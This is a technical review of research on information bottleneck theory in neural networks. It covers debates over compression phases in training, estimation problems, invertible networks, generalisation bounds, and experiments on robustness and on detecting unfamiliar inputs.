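Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). The measured rate now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that adds Gaussian noise instead of binning. Only the final layer of the ReLU network compressed, and its units had an S-shaped activation function.

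Their explanation is the one in the table above. Large weights push most of a tanh unit's outputs close to −1 or 1, and the outputs near each end share a bin. A ReLU has no upper limit, so growing weights spread its positive outputs over more bins. With the same four inputs and bin width as above, a ReLU's measured rate rises from 0 to 1.5 bits as the weights grow, then stays there. The true rate is 1.5 bits throughout, because the unit outputs zero for both negative inputs.

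A better estimator would not settle whether accurate networks compress their inputs, because the measured rate also depends on how much noise one chooses to assume. Suppose X is Gaussian with unit variance, one layer multiplies it by a, and the next layer divides by a. The network's output is the same for every a. If one assumes noise of unit variance after the first layer, the earlier formula for a Gaussian input gives a rate of 0.5 bits for a = 1 and 3.33 bits for a = 10. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that make identical predictions, and so generalise equally well, at different measured rates.

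They also looked for a link between measured compression and performance on new data, and found networks of all four kinds:

| | Predicted new data well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate fell | tanh network on the original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the inputs |
| Measured rate did not fall | ReLU network on the original task, linear network | Linear network with as many examples as inputs |

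Estimation error cannot explain the result for the linear networks, because their rate has an exact formula given an assumed noise level.

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the diffusion account. They trained tanh networks with the gradient of the whole training set, which removes the randomness between batches, and saw comparable compression. The change from large to small average gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress. They also objected on theoretical grounds that random motion of the weights creates uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with, while the rate concerns uncertainty about the input for one fixed set of weights.

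One of their experiments supports a weaker version of the original idea. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but it fell while the network was still fitting the relevant ones, and the total rate showed no compression phase. A network can therefore discard irrelevant detail while its total rate rises, which a plot of the total rate does not reveal.

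### Noise as part of the network

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training. This makes the rate meaningful, because it is then finite and depends on the weights. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, four-layer convolutional networks averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5.

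The rate did fall during training in some of these noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to *clustering*, in which a network maps inputs of the same class to nearby points. Noise makes nearby points hard to tell apart, so the rate is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters.

They illustrate this with one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the inputs are equally common and all four outputs remain distinguishable despite the noise, the rate is 2 bits. If the first three outputs become indistinguishable from each other but the fourth remains distinct, the rate drops to 0.811 bits. That equals H(Y), so this clustering would put the unit at the corner point, with no loss of prediction.

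The same idea explains the 2017 plots, because ordinary networks also cluster their inputs, and the binned rate drops when many outputs fall into the same bins. The earlier experiments therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the representation, not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also present evidence that compression may not cause good performance on new data.

Even with noise, the rate is hard to measure because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For one small network, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats would in theory have required 4 billion samples. The team used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

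Later measurements disagree. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarises several. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the task includes irrelevant information. Wickstrøm and colleagues reported both phases in 2023 for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, using a different kind of estimator. A 2022 review by Bernhard Geiger found that results depend heavily on the choice of estimator.

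### Networks that can reconstruct their input

One can avoid the measurement problem by building a network that provably keeps everything. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, did this for ImageNet. Each block of their network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

b and a + F(b),

where F is a small neural network. Anyone who has the output can compute F(b) from its first half and subtract it from the second half to recover a. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the output is 5 and 28, and 28 − 25 gives back the 3. F itself need not be invertible, so it can contain the usual convolutions and ReLUs.

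Ordinary image networks also shrink the picture, often by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which shrinks the picture without deleting any values. Information can be lost only at the end, when the network averages over positions and computes a score for each class.

| Network | Share of images misclassified | Parameters |
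|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard network | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, input padded with extra channels | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, same size throughout | 26.7% | 29 million |

The larger i-RevNet matched the standard network's accuracy but used about seven times as many parameters. An invertible network with a similar number of parameters to the standard one was 2 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning could narrow this gap, since they tried few settings.

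i-RevNet is stronger evidence than the theoretical result for tanh networks, where the surviving detail may be too fine to use, because Jacobsen and colleagues computed its inverse without significant rounding errors. But in deeper layers, images of the same class still moved closer together and the classes moved apart. The inverse is also very sensitive to small changes in many directions, so a little noise in T would probably hide much of the detail. A noise-based measure might well show compression in a network that discards nothing, which fits the clustering account.

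### A measure based on synergy

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to recover the compression phase by replacing the rate with a measure that uses *synergy*. Synergy is the information that several inputs give together but not separately, as in the exclusive-or example.

Their complexity term takes each of the N input features in turn. It adds the information that the feature alone gives about Q to the information that all the other features give about Q. It then averages these sums over the features and halves the result:

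(1/2N) Σ [I(all features except i; Q) + I(feature i; Q)].

Q is a variable built from the network's predictions and the labels, with extra weight on combinations that occur more often than they would by chance. The term is low when no small part of the input is enough to predict Q.

Westphal and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with five activation functions: tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish. The standard binned rate fell only for tanh, but the new complexity term rose and then fell for all five. The complexity term also fell in small networks learning five mathematical functions, and in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10. In the 20-layer classifiers it declined throughout training, without a separate compression phase. When the team fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort news headlines, the curves varied greatly between runs. They were more regular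 when the team first trained BERT on random labels for three epochs.

These results are weak evidence about the rate, because the new complexity term measures a different quantity. Suppose a network's output is always correct, so that Q equals the label. If the label is the first of two fair bits, the complexity term is 0.5 bits. If the label is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 otherwise, the term is zero, because neither bit alone predicts the label. The output's rate is 1 bit in both cases.

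The same example shows a second problem, which is that the term depends only on the data once a network predicts every label correctly. Two such networks get the same score even if one's hidden layers keep the whole input and the other's keep only the label. Westphal and colleagues also assume perfect training accuracy when they prove that their objective is never lower than the ordinary bottleneck objective.

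The experiments also have practical limits. The main ones still use binning, though the team reports reproducing them with another estimator. For CIFAR-10, the team first reduced each image's 3,072 pixel values to 50 components.

### Recovering a layer's own input

In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues studied how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, without estimating mutual information. They tested 13 trained models: nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and two of the same designs trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

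A convolutional layer reads its input in small patches. For each layer, the team took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the layer's output. They then measured *recoverability* on 8,000 other images:

R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches).

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average patch.

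In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer that reads more than one position at a time to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In the other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, it was still 0.66 and 0.79 in the last such layer. Deep layers thus pass on less of what they receive, at least in a form that a linear decoder can use.

Much of this comes from the design of the network rather than from learning. The team replaced each trained layer with a random one of the same shape and gave it the same patches. Averaged over layers, the trained version recovered less than the random one in 10 of the 13 models. Most of the differences were small, ranging from −0.103 for AlexNet to +0.039 for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In five models, the average difference was no larger than about 0.01, the level below which the team considers differences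 too small to trust. The number of independent directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of output channels, was a better guide to recoverability.

Training also had opposing effects on recoverability. Recoverability rose in 11 of the 13 models when the team gave random layers the directions that trained weights respond to, but fell in all 13 when they made random units fire as rarely as trained ones.

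Recoverability is closer to the usable information of Xu and colleagues than to the rate. It depends on the decoder, and wider decoders recovered more from the layers that squeeze their inputs most. It also gives more weight to directions in which the patches vary more, whether or not those directions matter for the label. Because it compares each layer with its own input in a trained network, it cannot show whether training has a compression phase.

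### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Learning is Forgetting*. They followed three OLMo2 language models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using copies saved during training, and also compared 47 finished models from six families.

Binning every unit of such a model would take far too much memory, so Conklin and colleagues use a softer version:

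1. Scale each internal vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into 100 weights that sum to 1.
3. Average these weights over many tokens (words or pieces of words), and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat this for tokens that share the same recent context. The average drop in entropy is the estimated information about that context.

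They apply the same procedure to the text that follows to estimate the retained relevance. "Context" here means one to four tokens, because longer sequences recur too rarely to count.

In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, both estimates rose early in training. The estimated rate then fell slowly once the prediction loss began to level off, much as the 2017 account predicts. The 1-billion-parameter model also went through the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. Size does not fully explain the difference, because in the older Pythia family, which was trained on far less text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

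Across the 47 models, the ratio of estimated relevance to estimated rate correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52). A lower rate alone was associated with better performance (−0.38), while relevance alone was not (0.08). These are correlations between models that differ in many other ways.

Conklin and colleagues conclude that training approaches optimal compression, but their evidence for "optimal" is weak. They could not compute the IB curve for full-sized vocabularies, so they used the diagonal, where relevance equals rate, instead. The paper acknowledges that the true curve can lie well below the diagonal when targets are uncertain, as next tokens usually are. The ratio of relevance to rate can also rise when a code loses information. For the noisy photographs, the lossless species code has a ratio of 0.53, while the blurred code, which loses 40% of the relevance, has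 a ratio of 0.60.

Compression did not always preserve the estimated relevance either. With a single token of context, relevance stayed about level as the rate fell, but with three or four tokens, it fell along with the rate. Conklin and colleagues suggest that preceding and following text are too alike for a model to compress one without the other.

The method also covers only a small part of the input, and information about the current token can fall without a fall in information about the whole preceding text. A language model without internal noise can also keep fine distinctions that 100 soft categories blur. But the two phases appeared again with 50 reference directions and with two other collections of text, so they seem to be a stable feature of the measure.

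### Accuracy at high and low rates

i-RevNet settles one side of the matter. Its layers keep the whole image until the final step, and the larger version is as accurate as a standard network, so high accuracy does not require a low rate in the hidden layers. That leaves open whether a low rate permits high accuracy, because a network that keeps everything cannot show what happens to one that keeps little.

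The class that i-RevNet predicts is itself a compressed representation that preserves the network's accuracy. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its rate is at most 9.97 bits. But i-RevNet computes that class from layers that keep every detail of the image, and its training objective doesn't penalize the rate. Experiments that add this penalty test whether a network can still learn an equally good representation. They have produced both the ten tight clusters on MNIST and the collapsed networks on CIFAR-10.

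## What compression does to performance on new data

Computing the IB curve requires knowing the joint distribution of X and Y, but a network learns from a finite set of examples. When there are few examples, a compressed representation can predict the labels of new inputs better than one that keeps all the information in X.

Suppose the photographs have 1,000 possible backgrounds instead of two, which makes 2,000 kinds of photograph, and one label in ten is still wrong. The training set has one labelled photograph of each kind. A model that keeps the full input can memorise all 2,000 labels and reach 100% accuracy on the training set. For a new photograph, it repeats the label it memorised for that kind, which matches the new label when both are correct or both are wrong. This happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that keeps only the species has 1,000 training labels for each species,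 so the majority label is almost certainly correct. Predicting that label gives about 90% accuracy on both the training set and new photographs.

Discarding the background lowers training accuracy by 10 points and raises accuracy on new data by 8. If the true label probabilities were known, the representations with and without the background would give equally accurate predictions.

### What a sample reveals about relevance

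Shamir and colleagues bounded the difference between the true relevance and Î(T;Y), the estimate computed from n examples. For an encoder chosen before seeing the examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|I(T;Y) − Î(T;Y)| ≤ (3|T| + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) + ((|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4)/n.

Here |T| and |Y| are the numbers of values that T and Y can take, and the result is in nats. The bound scales roughly as |T| ln n/√n and does not depend on the number of possible inputs, but it is loose. For a two-valued T, two labels and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 1.09 nats with 10,000 examples, although the relevance cannot exceed 0.69 nats. With a million examples, the bound is 0.16 nats.

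Training normally chooses the encoder using the same examples, and the main term in the bound then becomes √(|T| |X|) ln n/√n, up to a constant, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For images, |X| is far larger than any dataset. Shamir and colleagues also prove a finer bound that shrinks as the encoder treats different inputs more alike. It reaches zero when T ignores the input, in which case the estimated and true relevance are both zero.

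Each extra bit of rate roughly doubles |T|. Tishby and Zaslavsky subtracted the possible estimation error from the IB curve and found that the worst-case guarantee is best at an intermediate level of compression. Their conclusion that "compression is thus necessary for generalization" is stronger than the bound supports, because an error can be small even when its upper limit is large. The bound also concerns estimated information, not classification accuracy, and Shamir and colleagues connect the two only in special settings, such as choosing a topic for a document from many independently drawn words.

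### A low rate does not prevent memorising

In the example with 1,000 backgrounds, let T be the label that the training set gives for each kind of photograph. This *memorised code* has two values and a rate of about 1 bit, like the species code. On the training set it is at the corner point, with about 1 bit of relevance, while the species code has about 0.531 bits. On new labels, the memorised code has about 0.320 bits of relevance and is right 82% of the time. Anyone who computed the IB Lagrangian from the training set would therefore prefer the memorised code, even though it is the worse representation.

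*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives the general form of this counterexample. For any balanced two-class problem in which the input determines the label, an encoder can output the correct label for every training input. This encoder has a rate of 1 bit on the training set and fits it perfectly, but nothing limits its errors on other inputs.

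They also proved that compression does help when the features are fixed before training. If the features have an entropy of H bits, then

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to keep the difference between training and true error rates below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Lower entropy reduces this number exponentially, but so does tolerating a larger ε. Some problems really do need about 2^((H−1)/ε) examples, which is 2^100 for H = 2 and ε = 0.01. This is possible because a low entropy can hide a huge number of rare inputs. A variable with an entropy of 1 bit can have 1% of its probability spread over more than 2^90 values.

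Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues explain why the bounds for learned encoders are so weak. A version of these bounds that includes the rate also includes a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. It is therefore useful only when the sample is large enough that it probably includes every possible input several times.

### Counting what the encoder has memorised

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added a term for memorisation. They bound the *generalisation gap*, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training set. For an encoder fixed independently of the training set, the bound is roughly

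√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This would apply to an encoder trained on other data and then frozen. It improves on an earlier conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv and others, in which the gap grew with 2^I(X;T). The new bound contains only the surplus, I(X;T|Y), instead of the whole rate.

For an encoder learned from the training set S, the main part of the bound is

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n).

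The second term, I(encoder;S), measures how much the learned encoder depends on which training set it was trained on. In the photograph example, the species code would be the same for almost any training set, so its term is close to zero. The memorised code records the random errors in 2,000 labels, each with 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so its term is 938 bits.

One can apply the bound at any layer and use the lowest result. Deeper layers usually have less surplus, but the encoder up to that point has more parameters and can store more about the training set. Coarser bins lower the measured surplus but can change the network's loss. The bound settles this old difficulty with binning by adding a term for the change in loss.

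To test these quantities, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, using five training sets of 15,000 images and varying the architecture, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not penalise the rate during training, but estimated it afterwards by adding noise to the features. The table shows how well each measure predicted the generalisation gap in the loss.

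| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, averaged over layers | 0.848 | 0.212 |
| Rate, lowest layer | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Whole network's information about its training set | 0.537 | 0.292 |
| Surplus plus encoder's information, lowest layer | 0.863 | 0.851 |

The combined measure did best, but its lead over the average rate was small in rank correlation and much clearer in linear correlation. In a smaller experiment with 216 networks classifying points in a plane, the team held the estimated rate nearly constant. The combined measure again did best, though narrowly, with a linear correlation of 0.413, compared with 0.384 for the surplus and 0.371 for the rate.

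These results support a link between the rate and the generalisation gap, but they do not show that lowering the rate improves accuracy. The networks differed in several other ways, and a network can have a small gap but a large error. For example, a network that always guesses the same class has almost no gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit the gap, but not a necessary one.

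### Describing all the predictions together

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, argue that the rate is the wrong measure of simplicity. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a learned threshold, and 0 otherwise. This is about as simple as a classifier can be, and its generalisation gap shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. But if both outputs are equally common, the rate of its output stays at 1 bit (0.693 nats) however many examples there are.

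The solution is to measure how many nats it takes to describe all the predictions together. Take 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 new ones. Describing the 2,000 predictions separately takes 2,000 × 0.693 = 1,386 nats. But a threshold can divide 2,000 points in only 2,001 ways, so describing them together takes at most ln 2,001 = 7.6 nats. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the expected gap in the error rate is at most

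√(2 × description length / n),

where n is the number of training examples. The joint description gives a limit of 12 percentage points. The separate descriptions give 166, which is useless.

For representations, they prove a similar bound for K classes that holds for any decoder:

2 √((2 × description length of T + K + 2) / n).

The description length here is the divergence between the joint distribution of the representations of training and new data and a prior that must not depend on which inputs were in the training set. A lossy version allows small changes to the model if they barely affect the gap. This helps explain experiments by Geiger and Koch, in which performance on new data depended on how tightly representations clustered rather than on the rate. If T lies close to a few cluster centres, a short description is enough, even when the exact rate is infinite.

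The threshold example rules out bounds that count the full rate for every prediction. It does not refute the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which divides the information terms by n. Sefidgaran and colleagues find that bound unconvincing because it has shortcomings similar to those of an earlier bound whose other terms are too large in realistic settings.

Their theory also suggests replacing VIB's fixed prior with one that depends on the data. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) develops penalties based on such priors. These penalties resemble CEB's, which uses a separate Gaussian for each class, but their justification is a bound on the generalisation gap.

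### Accuracy with and without a penalty

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The concept scores can also carry unrelated details of the image, which makes them misleading explanations. The researchers treated the concept layer as T and penalised its rate in two ways, one with an entropy-based bound and the other with an estimate of the mutual information.

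They compared models with and without the penalty over five runs on CUB (birds), AwA2 (animals) and aPY (everyday objects). The table gives the change in class accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Models compared | Entropy-based penalty | Estimated-rate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 7 | +0.4 to +4.5 | +0.5 to +4.7 |
| AwA2 | 7 | −1.3 to +0.3 | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| aPY | 2 basic models | +5.3 for both | +5.6 and +6.3 |

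On CUB, either penalty improved every model. On aPY, the better basic model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network with no concept layer. On AwA2, accuracy fell in seven of the 14 comparisons and rose in six, although Galliamov and colleagues call the improvement consistent.

The gains on CUB and aPY show that adding a bottleneck penalty need not reduce accuracy on new data. The gains may not all come from compression, because the penalised models also needed a variational approximation that the originals lacked. The results fit the low-data gains on BloodMNIST, where much of the benefit also seemed to come from how the penalty arranged the representation.

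Robustness to adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes, raises a different trade-off. Training on attacked images makes a network more robust but usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Information bottleneck distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger, robust teacher. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a second teacher trained only on clean images. In *double distillation*, the student copies only the robust teacher's internal features, while in *joint distillation* it copies those of both teachers. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

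| Method | Clean images | Under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One robust teacher | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The second teacher raised clean accuracy by about 0.8 points with little change in robustness. With different weight-decay settings, clean accuracy rose by a similar amount, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 0.4 points. The original method also lost less robustness than the new ones when the student was very small.

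This experiment provides little evidence about compression. All three methods include the bottleneck distillation loss, so the experiment does not test what happens without it. The supposed compression term in that loss is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's features. Making the features more alike does not necessarily lower the rate, since the teacher's features may contain much information about the image. DisenIB's large lead on altered MNIST digits is more relevant, but DisenIB also differed from its rivals in ways other than its rate.

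### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A representation that keeps only the label can be ideal for classification but useless for other tasks. An encoder whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" must assign one of them even to a chest X-ray. To reject unfamiliar inputs, a system needs some of the information that the bottleneck treats as irrelevant.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) formalise this for training sets drawn from a single domain, such as photographs of colon tissue. They divide the input into class features, which determine the label within that domain, and domain features, which show what sort of image it is, and assume that the two are independent. Within the training data, the domain features then carry no information about the label, so a minimal sufficient representation keeps no information about them.

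Yang and colleagues go further and call the loss inevitable in supervised training. The proof does not establish that, because it assumes an encoder that minimises the bottleneck objective. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not explicitly penalise the encoder for retaining information about the input, and i-RevNet reached high accuracy while keeping all the information in the image until its final step. The bottleneck objective also does not specify how the encoder treats inputs that never occur in training. A network trained on tissue images could ignore all variation among them and still give an X-ray a very unusual T.

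Their experiments used 11 single-domain datasets and ordinary classifiers without a rate penalty. The table shows results for a ResNet50 fine-tuned on colon tissue. The detector is set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, either familiar or unfamiliar, and each figure is the share of the other kind that it gets wrong. The unfamiliar images come from eight datasets, including MNIST, house numbers and chest X-rays.

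| Detector | Outside images | Unseen classes of colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Energy score, from the classifier's outputs | 70.7% | 61.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in the classifier's features | 13.2% | 40.0% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| DINOv2 filter, then the classifier's features | 0.2% | 41.5% |

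(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the figure for MNIST, but that is the average over all eight outside datasets. For MNIST alone, it was 38.2%.)

The features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, separated tissue from other images almost perfectly but were poor at recognising new classes of tissue. Yang and colleagues therefore use them only as a filter. The filter rejects an image if it is further from its neighbours in the training set than 99% of the training images are. A second detector then checks the rest using the classifier's features. Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour detector cut the average error on outside images from 25.8% to 2.5% across ten datasets. It helped much less on the remaining dataset, photographs of rocks, because unusual training images made the threshold too lenient.

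The results show a weakness in some common detectors, but they provide little evidence that the classifier had discarded the domain features. With the same network, the error on outside images ranged from 70.7% to 12.5% depending on the detector, so the features still contained much of the necessary information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that good detection proves the information is present, but that a detector can also perform poorly when it is present.

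The best representation also depends on how it will be used. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) reviews self-supervised learning, which trains on data without labels, and describes the optimal representation there as an open question. Without labels, it is unclear which information is safe to discard.

Pan and colleagues list detecting unfamiliar inputs among the strengths of DisenIB, which aims to keep only the label in T. This can be consistent with the argument about lost domain features, because DisenIB's second representation, S, can still hold those features. T alone may also help if familiar images form tight clusters and unfamiliar ones fall between them, but minimising the rate on familiar data does not guarantee this arrangement.
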